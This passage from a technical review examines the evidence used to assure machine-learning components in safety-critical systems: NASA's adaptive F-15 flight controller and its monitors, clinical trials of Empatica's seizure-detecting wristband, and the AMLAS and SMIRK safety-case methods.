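3. A Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS) network learned the valid differences, so that it could recall them when the aircraft returned to similar conditions.
4. The controller used the derivatives to make the aircraft respond like a reference model with good handling.
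5. A safety monitor checked that the derivatives were within known limits.

Engineers normally estimate derivatives after a flight, according to Tech Briefs, but this system needed them within seconds. The estimator started with 26 derivatives, but NASA later cut it to 13 because pilots tend to move several control surfaces together, which makes it hard to tell which surface caused which motion. For the other 13, the controller had only the pre-trained values.

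A DCS network is a self-organising map without a fixed grid. Its prototypes, or nodes, move towards each input as they do on Kohonen's map, but a node's neighbours are the nodes it is linked to by learned connections. The network strengthens the connection between the two nodes nearest to an input and lets unused connections fade, a form of Hebbian learning. It can also add nodes where its errors remain large. NASA chose the design because it can grow and has a long-term memory.

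The DCS network estimates corrections to aerodynamic values rather than classifying inputs, and its estimates can be slightly or badly wrong. The classifier in this case is a monitor that the West Virginia researchers proposed, an SVDD that labels the data entering the network as normal or novel.

NASA used its own, much simpler safety monitor because the learning software did not run on the flight control computer. The monitor scaled the derivatives to between 0 and 1, combined them in groups into checksums, and compared these with stored values. One large error, or a smaller one that lasted too long, made the system fall back to a more basic mode. This method catches corrupted numbers but can miss wrong values that look plausible. If a checksum is a plain sum, two errors of equal size and opposite sign in the same group also cancel out.

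### What the stability proof covers

A network that learns in flight might never settle, and its corrections could swing back and forth or grow without limit. To rule this out, the West Virginia researchers used a method that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. It reduces the state of a system to a single number, V, which measures how far the system is from rest. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, give three conditions for a Lyapunov function, with the resting state at zero:

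1. V(0) = 0.
2. V(x) > 0 for every other state x in the region.
3. V(x(t + 1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ 0, so V never rises from one step to the next.

If such a function exists, the system is stable, meaning that if it starts near the resting state, it stays nearby. If V falls at every step, the system is asymptotically stable and moves closer and closer to the resting state. If this happens from every starting point, the stability is global.

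For example, suppose a single node starts at 3, the input is always 5, and the node moves half of the remaining distance at each step. Let V be the squared distance between the node and the input. V starts at 4 and falls to 1, 0.25 and then 0.06. It would also fall towards 0 from any other starting point, so the node's learning is globally asymptotically stable.

The West Virginia researchers constructed a Lyapunov function for the DCS network and proved that its learning is globally asymptotically stable while the data come from a fixed source. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, applies the approach to two other types of network and proves that learning converges within a bounded time. Results for ordinary self-organising maps with several features are much weaker, so an assessor should examine the proof's assumptions closely.

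According to Yerramalla's summary, the approach applies only to data that do not vary. Data from an aircraft in steady flight might roughly meet this requirement. When a control surface jams, the data change abruptly, just when the aircraft needs the network most. In the example, if the input jumps to 9 after the node has settled at 5, V rises from 0 to 16 and the third condition no longer holds. The proof applies again only if the data stop changing.

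Stable learning can also converge on a wrong value. If a faulty estimator supplies 5 when the true value is 7, V falls to zero just as smoothly and the node settles on 5. Yerramalla calls stability a "heuristic measure of correctness", which seems about right.

For changing data, the researchers therefore monitor the learning as it happens. They calculate four "Lyapunov-like" functions from the distances between the network's nodes and the incoming data. These functions are not guaranteed to fall. A sudden rise shows that the network no longer matches its data, and a return towards zero shows that it has adapted. Each function responds to a different aspect of the learning, and *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) describes a way to combine several into one system.

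### Two failures in a simulator

Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues tested the monitors on an F-15 simulator at the university. The data were for one of the five small networks that NASA had divided the DCS network into. Each data point, or frame, had four sensor readings and three differences between the estimated and the pre-trained derivatives. The simulator produced 20 frames a second.

They simulated 40 seconds of normal flight and trained an SVDD on the resulting 800 frames. They then ran two ten-second flights of 200 frames, each with a failure at frame 100. In one, the left stabilator, half of the movable tailplane, jammed at 3 degrees. In the other, the right aileron lost half its surface.

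In both flights, the SVDD gave its highest novelty scores after frame 100. The scores were higher for the broken aileron, and much of that flight's data fell outside the boundary. The four stability monitors spiked at frame 100. They fell back towards zero within about 50 frames (2.5 seconds) after the stabilator jammed, but took longer after the aileron broke. Liu and colleagues say that confidence in the network's output drops drastically during this time, and they interpret the return to zero as a sign that the network had accommodated the failure. The return shows that the network matched its data again, but it doesn't show whether a pilot could then have flown the aircraft.

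The study shows that the monitors can work, but it gives no rate of missed failures or false alarms, and two failures were too few to supply a useful one. Even if the two had been a random sample of all possible failures, detecting both would show with 95% confidence only that the SVDD misses no more than 78% of failures. Both failures were also sudden and large. Data from a hinge that slowly wears loose might stay inside the SVDD's boundary for a long time.

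There is even less evidence on false alarms. The two test flights contained ten seconds of normal flying between them. Even if the SVDD had raised no false alarms in that time, the 95% upper limit would be about 1,080 an hour. The 800 training frames came from a single run, and frames a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so they cover little of what a pilot normally does. If those 40 seconds did not include a steep turn, the SVDD could classify one as damage. The training and test data came from the same simulator, so the study could not test how well the boundary would fit a real F-15.

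A gust can push a few frames outside the boundary even when nothing has broken. In later work by the group, *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) distinguish such disturbances from failures by how far the data go outside the boundary and for how long. They also keep the disturbances from reaching the network. As with the fire detector, waiting for more odd readings delays the response.

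They also found that the stability monitors are effective only for a network that learns from each frame as it arrives, not for one that buffers data and learns in batches. For batch learning, they attach a confidence measure, the validity index, to each output. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reports that the index identifies regions where the network fits poorly because it has seen too little data or has not learned enough. Liu also made SVDD training fast enough for use in flight. Doubling the data multiplies the processing time by about eight with the ordinary method and by a little over three with Liu's.

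### The wrong nozzle

The best-documented fault in the programme was in the pre-trained network, which did no further learning. The developers had trained it on aerodynamic data for square engine nozzles, but the test aircraft had round ones. According to Williams, nobody realised this until after the 1999 flights.

Flight International reported 15 flights in four weeks, at speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2, and quoted NASA as saying that the system "operated extremely well, although in the pitch mode it overshot a bit". Some pilots found it "a bit sloppy", but NASA added that this was relative, because the test aircraft handled much better than a conventional F-15. Engineers correctly blamed the poor pitch handling on inaccurate derivatives, and the nozzle was the cause of the inaccuracy.

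Most kinds of evidence would not have revealed the mistake. The network could have reproduced its data perfectly and still been wrong, because the data described a different aircraft. Examples held back from the same database would have contained the same error, so the network would have passed a test on them. A generalisation bound would have limited how often the network's outputs differed from the wrong data, and a point-by-point comparison like the Safety Net's would have confirmed that they matched. A range check would probably have accepted the values too, since they were reasonable for an F-15 with square nozzles.

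An SVDD might have caught the error, depending on its training data. The 1999 system had no parameter estimator, but if it had, the derivatives estimated in a simulator built on the square-nozzle data would have matched the pre-trained ones. An SVDD trained in that simulator could then have flagged derivatives that differed from these on the first real flight. One trained on recordings from the aircraft would have treated the differing derivatives as normal.

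Measurements from the real aircraft were much more likely to expose the mistake, because they did not depend on the database. An engineer who knew the aircraft might also have noticed that some derivatives looked wrong for round nozzles. But the easiest check was to compare the configuration named in the database with the aircraft in the hangar. Kurd and Kelly's preference for evidence about the finished product is sensible in general, but here a record of where the training data came from would have been more useful than a thousand held-out examples. The fire detector could have a similar mismatch if the plant fitted a newer model of smoke sensor after the developer had made all her recordings.

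### The 2003 flights

When NASA restarted the programme in 2001, it decided not to retrain the network and instead used the error to test whether the parameter estimator and the DCS network could find and correct it in flight.

NASA flew the complete system in open loop in the summer of 2003. The DCS network learned during the flights. The aircraft recorded the network's corrections and sent them to the ground but not to the controller, so a bad correction could do no harm. A plant owner could test a fire detector the same way, by recording its alarms for a year without connecting it to the sprinklers.

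At Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, an automatic manoeuvre moved each control surface at its own frequency for 15 seconds, which let the estimator separate their effects. Williams compares two runs of it for the derivatives that matter most in pitch:

| Correction to the pre-trained value | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pitching moment from angle of attack | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Pitching moment from tail movement | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
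| Vertical force from angle of attack | 0.0017 | 0.0030 |
| Vertical force from tail movement | −0.0012 | −0.0006 |

The corrections to the pitching moment agree well. The correction for angle of attack changed the pre-trained value by more than 50%, so the estimator had found a large error. The corrections to the vertical force differ by a factor of nearly two, but both are small compared with the values they correct. For the tail's effect on pitching moment, the DCS network used the pre-trained value until the first valid estimate arrived, about four seconds into the manoeuvre, and then followed and smoothed the estimates.

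Williams next added the corrections to a simulation and repeated a pitch-response test. The simulated aircraft now behaved more like the real one. Its predicted handling improved from Level 2 (acceptable but in need of improvement) to Level 1 (satisfactory). A second method predicted an improvement of more than two points on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which pilots rate handling from 1 (best) to 10. The response still fell short of the reference model, and Williams suggests that errors in the 13 derivatives the estimator no longer covered may explain this.

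This was a prediction, since no pilot flew the corrected aircraft. The corrections in the simulation were averages of the estimator's valid results, not outputs of the DCS network. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the estimator worked, but much weaker evidence for the network that was supposed to learn from it. The nozzle error was also constant from take-off, whereas NASA wanted the system for damage that occurs in mid-flight.

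An open-loop test also leaves out feedback. Once the corrections reach the controller, they change how the aircraft moves, which changes the data for the next corrections. Recordings from an open-loop flight also cannot show how the pilot reacts to the corrections.

### Later flights with a different network

NASA closed the loop in early 2006 with a different design, a simplified "sigma-pi" network that sums its inputs after multiplying each by an adjustable weight. It had no parameter estimator and learned directly from the difference between the aircraft's response and the reference model. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which the flight computer imitated a jammed left stabilator while two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft. With the network on, the pitch response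 generally improved, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilots' corrections and its response reinforced each other. In slides on these flights, Bosworth adds that the pilots unconsciously compensated for the lopsided controls, and that their linked stick movements made learning harder. NASA had already had to cut down the earlier parameter estimator because of linked control movements.

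In another set of flights, researchers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to angle of attack. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, which is how much extra lag the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. At the most severe setting that NASA had flown with the network on, the margin was 17 degrees without the network and 46 degrees with it.

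That is a large gain, but the weights did not settle when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at that setting, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but with a smaller safety margin at high frequencies, which the network could not measure. Yerramalla's stability analysis also covers sigma-pi networks, but only for data that stay the same, and the data from a manoeuvring aircraft change. To calculate the 46 degrees, Bosworth had to hold the weights at their average over the manoeuvre, so the figure applies to a network that is no longer learning.

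## Clinical trials and field records of a seizure detector

The West Virginia researchers tested only two failures, although they could simulate aircraft failures at will. Researchers testing a seizure detector have to record patients and wait for seizures to occur. Even so, one family of detectors, from Empatica, a company based in Milan and Boston, has a record of several thousand seizures. The company's wristband alerts a caregiver by phone when it detects a convulsive seizure.

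In a convulsive seizure, the muscles stiffen and then jerk rhythmically. Such seizures are a major risk factor for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), especially when the person is alone. The wristband measures movement with an accelerometer and also measures electrodermal activity, the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises when the nervous system activates the sweat glands. In hospital, doctors use video and electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to determine whether a seizure occurred.

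### Support vector machines in the prototypes

The detector started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Poh used SVMs to separate seizures from ordinary movement (*Continuous Assessment of Epileptic Seizures with Wrist-worn Biosensors*, 2011). The journal version, *Convulsive seizure detection using a wrist-worn electrodermal activity and accelerometry biosensor* (Poh, Loddenkemper and colleagues, 2012), reports 15 of 16 seizures detected in 4,213 hours of recordings from 80 patients, with 0.74 false alarms a day. All 16 seizures came from seven children. Poh calls the classifiers "semi-patient-specific", which implies that a patient's own recordings helped to train the version tested on that patient. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how the detector would perform on a new patient.

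Onorati, Regalia and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-center clinical assessment of improved wearable multimodal convulsive seizure detectors*, trained nonlinear SVMs. Their data were 5,928 hours of recordings from 69 patients at six hospitals, with 55 convulsive seizures in 22 of the patients. Their software calculated features from ten-second windows, starting a new one every 2.5 seconds. They compared Poh's 19 features with a set of 46 and with 25 chosen from the 46.

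To test on every patient, they divided the patients into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. The last column shows what happened when they lowered the alarm threshold until the detector caught all 55 seizures:

| Features | Seizures detected, out of 55 | False alarms a day | False alarms a day if no seizure is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
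| 19 | 46 | 0.29 | 16.7 |
| 46 | 51 | 0.21 | 1.26 |
| 25 | 52 | 0.20 | 5.9 |

The 25-feature detector missed three seizures, all from the youngest patient, a four-year-old whose arm moved little and whose skin conductance showed no significant change. Catching those three would have caused about 30 times as many false alarms. The fire detector has the same trade-off between missing a smouldering cable and raising more false alarms.

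These figures probably overstate performance somewhat, because Onorati and colleagues chose each threshold from the pooled test results, as the best compromise between misses and false alarms. They also tested each group of patients with a differently trained SVM, so no single classifier produced the whole row of results.

The published record doesn't establish whether the product on sale is an SVM. The 2017 paper describes a plan to retrain the 25-feature version on all the data and test it on new patients, which makes an SVM plausible for the first product. The documents for its clearance mention only "algorithms", and a 2021 paper on a later version describes a "pre-trained classification model" with 40 features. Outsiders could not easily rebuild even the 2017 detector, because its developers did not specify the 25 features further, as *Detecting Tonic-Clonic Seizures in Multimodal Biosignal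 Data From Wearables* (2021) points out. This uncertainty hardly matters for the trials, because a count of missed seizures means the same thing for any type of classifier.

### Forty seizures out of forty

The US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2018) records that the agency received Empatica's application for the Embrace wristband, number K172935, in September 2017 and cleared the device in January 2018. The agency found it "substantially equivalent", meaning as safe and effective as a device already on the market. That device detects seizures from the electrical activity of the upper-arm muscle.

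Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reproduces the summary of the application. The test data came from 135 patients in hospital epilepsy units and covered 6,530 hours, or 272 days. The algorithm detected all 40 convulsive seizures, which occurred in 22 patients. It also raised 0.43 false alarms a day, about 117 in total and roughly three for every real seizure.

If the 40 seizures were independent, detecting all of them gives a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit of 0.05^(1/40), or 92.8%, on the true detection rate, so the device could still miss about 7 seizures in 100.

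The clearance covered adults at rest, at home or in a healthcare facility. But none of the 135 patients was at home, and 76 were children. The summary does not give the number of seizures that occurred in adults or at rest. If half of the 40 seizures were in resting adults, the lower limit for the cleared use would be 86%.

### Several seizures from one patient

Seizures in the same patient tend to look alike, so 40 seizures from 22 people are worth less than 40 from 40 people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. If each patient has m seizures and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient, then n seizures are worth about

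n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Here m averages 1.8. If ρ is 0, all 40 count separately. If ρ is 1, the device either always or never detects a given patient's seizures, and the sample shrinks to 22 patients. The lower limit then falls from 92.8% to 87.3%.

The application gives a corrected detection rate of 0.9334. It does not show the calculation, but Empatica's 2021 paper describes a correction that estimates the correlation within patients and then applies the Wilson score method. This method in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data before calculating the rate, so a perfect record gives a rate below 100%. With 25 effective seizures, the result is (25 + 1.92)/(25 + 3.84) = 0.9334, which matches the published figure. The correction therefore appears to have treated the 40 seizures as 25.

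The published 95% interval for the detection rate, 92.1% to 94.2%, is far too narrow for a test with only 25 seizures, and it excludes the observed rate of 100%. Wilson's method gives an interval of 87% to 100%. An assessor should ask how Empatica calculated the published interval before relying on it.

### The prospective hospital study

For a later clearance, the company ran a stricter test, reported in *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* (Onorati, Regalia and colleagues, 2021). The researchers fixed every parameter of the algorithm beforehand and tested it on patients whose data had not been used to train it. The algorithm processed stored recordings in the order it would have received them on the wrist.

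Hospital technicians first cut irrelevant stretches from the video and EEG recordings. Three neurologists then reviewed the rest independently, without seeing the wristband's data or the algorithm's output, so the alarm could not influence their judgments. An event counted as a convulsive seizure if at least two of them agreed. However, a seizure that the technicians cut out by mistake would never have reached the neurologists.

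The study applied two pass marks to children and adults separately. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate had to exceed 0.7, and the detector had to raise fewer than 2 false alarms a day.

| | Children (6–20) | Adults (21–63) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 85 | 67 | 152 |
| Patients with seizures | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Seizures detected | 34 of 35 | 31 of 31 | 65 of 66 |
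| Corrected detection rate | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 95% interval | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| False alarms a day | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The detector passed comfortably in both groups. It missed one seizure, in a child whose convulsions were rather mild. The false alarm rate was higher among children, mainly because of a few who were very active, and nearly half of the children had no false alarms. Across all patients, only 65 of 422 alarms were for actual seizures.

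The adult column also shows a limit of the correction, which has no visible effect when the detector misses no seizures, because such a test cannot show whether misses cluster. The published figures for 31 seizures from only 18 people match those Wilson's method gives for 31 entirely independent seizures, 0.94 with an interval from 0.89 to 1.00. In the wristband's less sensitive setting, called Active mode, the detector missed three of the children's seizures, and the correction lowered the bottom of the interval to 0.72, compared with 0.78 for independent seizures.

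During rest, when SUDEP is most likely to go unwitnessed, the algorithm raised no false alarms in 3,995 hours, which supports a false alarm rate below about one in 55 days. It detected 12 of 13 seizures in resting children and all 7 in resting adults, but with so few seizures, the lower confidence limits for sensitivity were only 0.65. This did not count as a failure because the pass mark of 0.7 applied to rest and activity combined.

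Onorati and colleagues excluded half of their 304 patients from the results: 112 who wore the sensor on the ankle, 22 who were under six, one without a diagnosis of epilepsy and 17 because of lost data, non-compliance or withdrawal. They say that the FDA asked for a single sensor position and that they chose the wrist. They also acknowledge that some of the exclusion criteria were not set before the study began. The age limit removes patients like the four-year-old on whose seizures all three SVMs failed in 2017. Restricting a device to one position and a minimum age is reasonable if the label states both restrictions, but a developer who makes such choices after seeing the results can improve the score without improving the device.

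On average, detection took 37 seconds and the seizures lasted 85 seconds. Onorati and colleagues consider this fast enough for a nearby caregiver to turn the patient over, because dangerous changes in breathing and heartbeat may begin about 50 to 150 seconds after a seizure starts. The two pass marks included no deadline, unlike the fire detector's requirement.

### At home, with nobody watching

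Hospital patients can brush their teeth, dance and shake dice, but they don't dig gardens or ride bicycles over cobbles. Two conference abstracts from Empatica cover ordinary life:

| | Chen, Regalia and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Evaluation of an FDA-cleared Wrist-worn Seizure Detector* | Chen, Bistoni and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance of an FDA-Cleared Seizure Detector* |
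|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,444 | 35 |
| Seizures detected | 6,112 of 6,346 | 103 of 107 |
| Corrected detection rate | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| False alarms a day | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The 2024 figures are for the normal, high-sensitivity setting. Using the low-sensitivity setting for waking activity cut false alarms to 0.29 a day but lowered the corrected detection rate to 0.80. The 2025 study tested an existing algorithm in a new wristband with new sensors, which was a sensible precaution because the earlier tests had used the old ones.

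The sample of 6,346 seizures is very large for this field, but its size does not correct for how the seizures were counted. In the 2024 study, a seizure entered the total if the wristband sounded and the user confirmed it, or if the user logged a missed one by hand. The phone prompts somebody to decide what happened only after an alarm, so nothing prompts the user to record a miss. If the patient is asleep and alone, a missed seizure may go unnoticed, and it is then absent from both the misses and the total. The 2021 hospital study warned that patients are well known to under-report convulsive seizures, which can make the detection rate look much too high.

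Users logged 234 missed seizures. If all the detections were genuine, the true detection rate depends on how many other misses went unrecorded:

| Share of missed seizures that users logged | Actual misses | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 234 | 96.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 468 | 92.9% |
| 1 in 4 | 936 | 86.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 2,340 | 72.3% |

The narrow confidence interval around 0.96 allows only for chance, not for misses that users did not log. The conclusion that the device exceeds 0.7 is more robust, because it would be wrong only if users logged fewer than about 1 in 11 misses. That seems unlikely for people who live with a caregiver, but less unlikely for someone who lives alone.

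The choice of data may also make the false alarm rate look lower than it is. The 2024 study kept only months in which the patient wore the band for more than 22 days out of 30 and had either reviewed every alarm or received none. Patients who grew tired of false alarms and stopped reviewing them or wearing the band would drop out of the count. The rate could also be overstated if a caregiver arrives after a short seizure has ended and marks a correct alarm as false.

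In the 2025 study, two raters improved the labels by examining the sensor signals without knowing the source of each event. But they reviewed only events that the device or a person had reported, so they never saw seizures that both had missed. A rater who sees only movement and skin conductance will also have trouble recognising a seizure that barely affects either.

Finding seizures that the detector missed and nobody recorded requires a reliable record that is kept whether or not the alarm sounds. According to the 2017 paper, portable EEG was reliable but too uncomfortable for everyday use. In some preliminary studies, observers stayed with patients outside hospital and labelled all the patients' activities, and an earlier version of the algorithm performed about as well there as in hospital. Observing a few dozen patients this way would reveal more about missed seizures than collecting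 self-reports from another thousand.

### Who ran the studies

Empatica funded both home studies. All four people named on the 2025 abstract and four of the five on the 2024 abstract gave the company as their affiliation. Seven of the 2017 paper's authors were Empatica employees, although charities and drug companies paid for some of the work. On the 2021 paper, three authors held shares in the company and another chaired its board. Empatica owns the sensor data from that study and offers other researchers the seizure counts and the algorithm's outputs on request.

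Manufacturers normally pay for trials of their own devices, and this alone is no reason to dismiss the results. Their credibility depends on which decisions the company could still influence. In the 2021 study, the company could not easily influence the labels, because the neurologists worked blind, or the classifier, because it was frozen. It could more easily have influenced which patients and months were included. Trials of other makers' devices suggest that the figures are plausible. Onorati and colleagues cited two such trials in 2021. In one, a muscle sensor worn on the upper arm detected 30 of 32 convulsive seizures with 0.67 false alarms a day. In the other, a wrist accelerometer detected 90% with 0.2 false alarms a day.

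### Good enough for a caregiver

The FDA cleared the wristband in 2018 as an "adjunct" to seizure monitoring. Other care continues as before, and nobody is supposed to remove a safeguard because the patient wears it. The fair comparison is therefore with the same patient without a wristband. If nobody would otherwise notice a seizure at night, a device that catches 9 out of 10 is a great improvement, and its tenth seizure leaves the patient no worse off than before. (This holds only if the family does not start to rely on the device and stop checking.)

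A pass mark of 0.7 makes sense on those terms, and a small trial can show that a detector meets it. If the detector caught all of 11 independent seizures, the lower limit of the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be above 0.7. An international working group, quoted in *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy* (2021), endorses validated wearables for convulsive seizures when there are significant safety concerns, especially for unsupervised patients. It does not recommend them for other types of seizure.

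The plant owner wants to connect his detector, which may miss at most 1 fire in 1,000, to the sprinklers. Detecting 40 seizures out of 40 is still consistent with a miss rate 72 times that limit. The home record has more than twice the 2,995 demands he needs, but its users logged 37 misses per 1,000 seizures. A fire detector with that record would fail his requirement even if users had logged every miss.

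False alarms also have far worse consequences in the plant. At 0.75 false alarms a day, the wristband sounds falsely about 274 times a year, and each time a caregiver makes a phone call or looks into a bedroom. A detector with the same false alarm rate in the plant would flood it about 274 times a year.

A correct alarm does not protect the patient unless someone responds. The 2017 paper noted that no device had been shown to reduce the risk of SUDEP, and showing a reduction would take very large studies. In one probable case of SUDEP, the sensor sent an alert but nobody came. The trials would count that as a successful detection, although the complete safety function failed on demand.

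## How safety cases and regulators combine the evidence

The developer of the fire detector could now have a test on 2,995 fires with no failures, a few proofs, inspection notes and a monitor's error rates. Each supports a different claim, and somebody has to judge whether together they justify connecting the detector to the sprinklers.

### The Aston and Lloyd's Register guidelines

In the late 1990s, Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses safety and quality, wrote guidelines to help assessors trained on ordinary software judge neural networks. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues say an assessor has to check both that the developers worked in a controlled and planned way and that the network passed its tests and meets its specification. They consider neither check enough on its own.

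The program that trains a network can be compared to a compiler, and the finished weights to machine code. The training program is fairly small and does not depend on the application, so assessors can examine it with existing methods. But the data become part of the "program", and developers have to control them as strictly as any other project document. They also have to record the random seeds, which determine the starting weights and how the data are divided, so that others can repeat the training.

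The first trial was on Questar, a sleep monitor that Oxford University developed with Oxford Instruments. It reads the brain's electrical activity and scores the patient's wakefulness every second. Questar scores a night in ten seconds, while an expert working by hand in 30-second steps needs about an hour. The assessors praised the testing, which included a comparison with hand scoring on 7,200 samples. But the developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project and had not asked doctors how serious each kind of error would be. Questar also tended to classify unfamiliar data as "wakefulness" and had no monitor to detect such data, which is the danger Bishop had described in 1994. Nobody had studied how it would respond to a different make of recorder.

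The second trial was on an early prototype for controlling car engines. Aston and a manufacturer wanted a neural network to replace interpolation between entries in the engine's lookup tables. The assessors found that the developers had not ranked their objectives and had left their early findings scattered through notebooks. The developers had also assumed, without testing, that the noise in the data had the same spread everywhere.

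Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors should be able to check a well-run neural network project about as effectively as conventional software. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from trials on two projects, one of them from Aston itself. Assessors found real omissions in the trials, but the trials did not measure how many faults they missed. Nabney and colleagues also admit that few useful tests of data quality existed, so on some points assessors could check only that developers had followed rules of thumb.

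### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), links each piece of evidence to a specific claim in the safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS. The last column of the table below applies them to the fire detector.

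| Stage | Evidence produced | For the fire detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component; the safety requirements given to the component | A description of the plant, sensors and sprinklers; at most 1 missed fire in 1,000, with limits on delay and false alarms |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and the results of checking them | The same limits restated for recordings, including some from dusty sensors; a review by fire engineers |
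| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; three separate data sets; a log of how the developers made them; validation results | Fires for training, internal testing and final verification, with video of each burn to check the labels |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Why the developer chose an SVM, and how many candidates she tried |
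| 5. Verification | Test results, any proofs, and a justification of the data used | 2,995 fresh fires without a miss; a proof that the alarm sounds above 200 °C |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, and an integration test plan with results | Repeat tests on the alarm's own chip; a novelty detector and a plan for responding to it |

The top claim in the resulting argument is that the detector meets its safety requirements in this plant. One branch below it covers development, where the clean test supports the claim that the detector misses at most 1 fire in 1,000, but only if the recordings are relevant to the plant and correctly labelled. The other branch covers deployment and has to show that the installed detector gives the same answers as the laboratory version.

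NASA's network for the wrong engine nozzles would have failed on relevance. A similar problem arises in Paterson and colleagues' worked example, a car that must recognise stop signs on British roads. Some of the images come from Germany, so the developers have to find and remove those with irrelevant signs.

The stop-sign example also shows how a requirement can change when developers restate it for a learned component. The car must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The developers combine these into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score depends on missed, false and misplaced detections, so two detectors with the same score can miss different numbers of signs. Paterson and colleagues accept that the developers still have to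 show that meeting this threshold satisfies all three original limits.

Developers following AMLAS deliberately include many difficult cases in the verification data. This helps them find weaknesses, but to measure the miss rate they also need a separate set of fires in which each kind is as common as it is at the plant.

AMLAS lets developers return to an earlier stage when a test fails, but if they retrain the fire detector, they need to test it on new fires.

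AMLAS has no list of approved model types. The developer has to justify her choice in each case, using the log of design decisions as evidence. AMLAS deals mainly with classifiers that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and Paterson and colleagues leave unsupervised learning to future work. An SVM fits this scope well, but a self-organising map is an awkward case because it learns its prototypes without labels and the developer adds the labels afterwards.

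Others have already used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system much like the fire detector. Paterson and colleagues cite the complete safety argument for that system, which centres on the same two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Most safety cases are confidential. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published one in full, with its code and data, for an emergency brake that stops a simulated car before it hits a pedestrian. They followed AMLAS and produced 34 items of evidence, even though the operating domain is very simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h in clear daylight on an otherwise empty country road with at most one pedestrian.

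When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK uses a neural network to look for a pedestrian in the camera image. If the network finds one, an out-of-distribution check, a form of novelty detector, compares that part of the image with the training data. A few fixed rules then reject physically absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

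The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something harmless, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking, and the driver could do nothing about that. They set numerical limits for both dangers, but did not derive all of them from an acceptable level of risk. They took the 93% detection requirement from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then judged it suitable through a feasibility analysis and system tests.

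The images came from a simulator with eight human figures and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes. Three figures were for training, two for internal tests and three for final verification. Engineers from a company that had taken no part in developing the network led the verification, on 208,884 images. These were the results, with and without the out-of-distribution check:

| | Limit | Network alone | With the check |
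|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly located within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the check, the network had too many false positives. The check rejected every basic shape, and most of the remaining false positives were distant children whom the network had found but outlined badly. But the check also increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres about eighteenfold.

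Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met all its requirements. But their written requirement was that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, and the last row of the table shows that SMIRK failed it. Their results tables allow 3% of sequences to fail, with no explanation for the looser limit.

According to the published counts, the check rejected 2,762 images in which the network had correctly located a pedestrian, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 showed the same figure, a male construction worker, whom the check probably rejected because he looked unlike the three figures in the training data. The three verification figures appear about equally often, so the miss rate for the worker at this distance is roughly 9%, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group and show that the results for children meet the limits, but they do not discuss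 the worker, even though they require SMIRK to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

SMIRK also ignores an object in every later image once the check has rejected it, so a clearer view a moment later cannot correct a wrong rejection.

#### How the check works

The out-of-distribution check is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It is trained to rebuild images like those in its training data accurately. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar.

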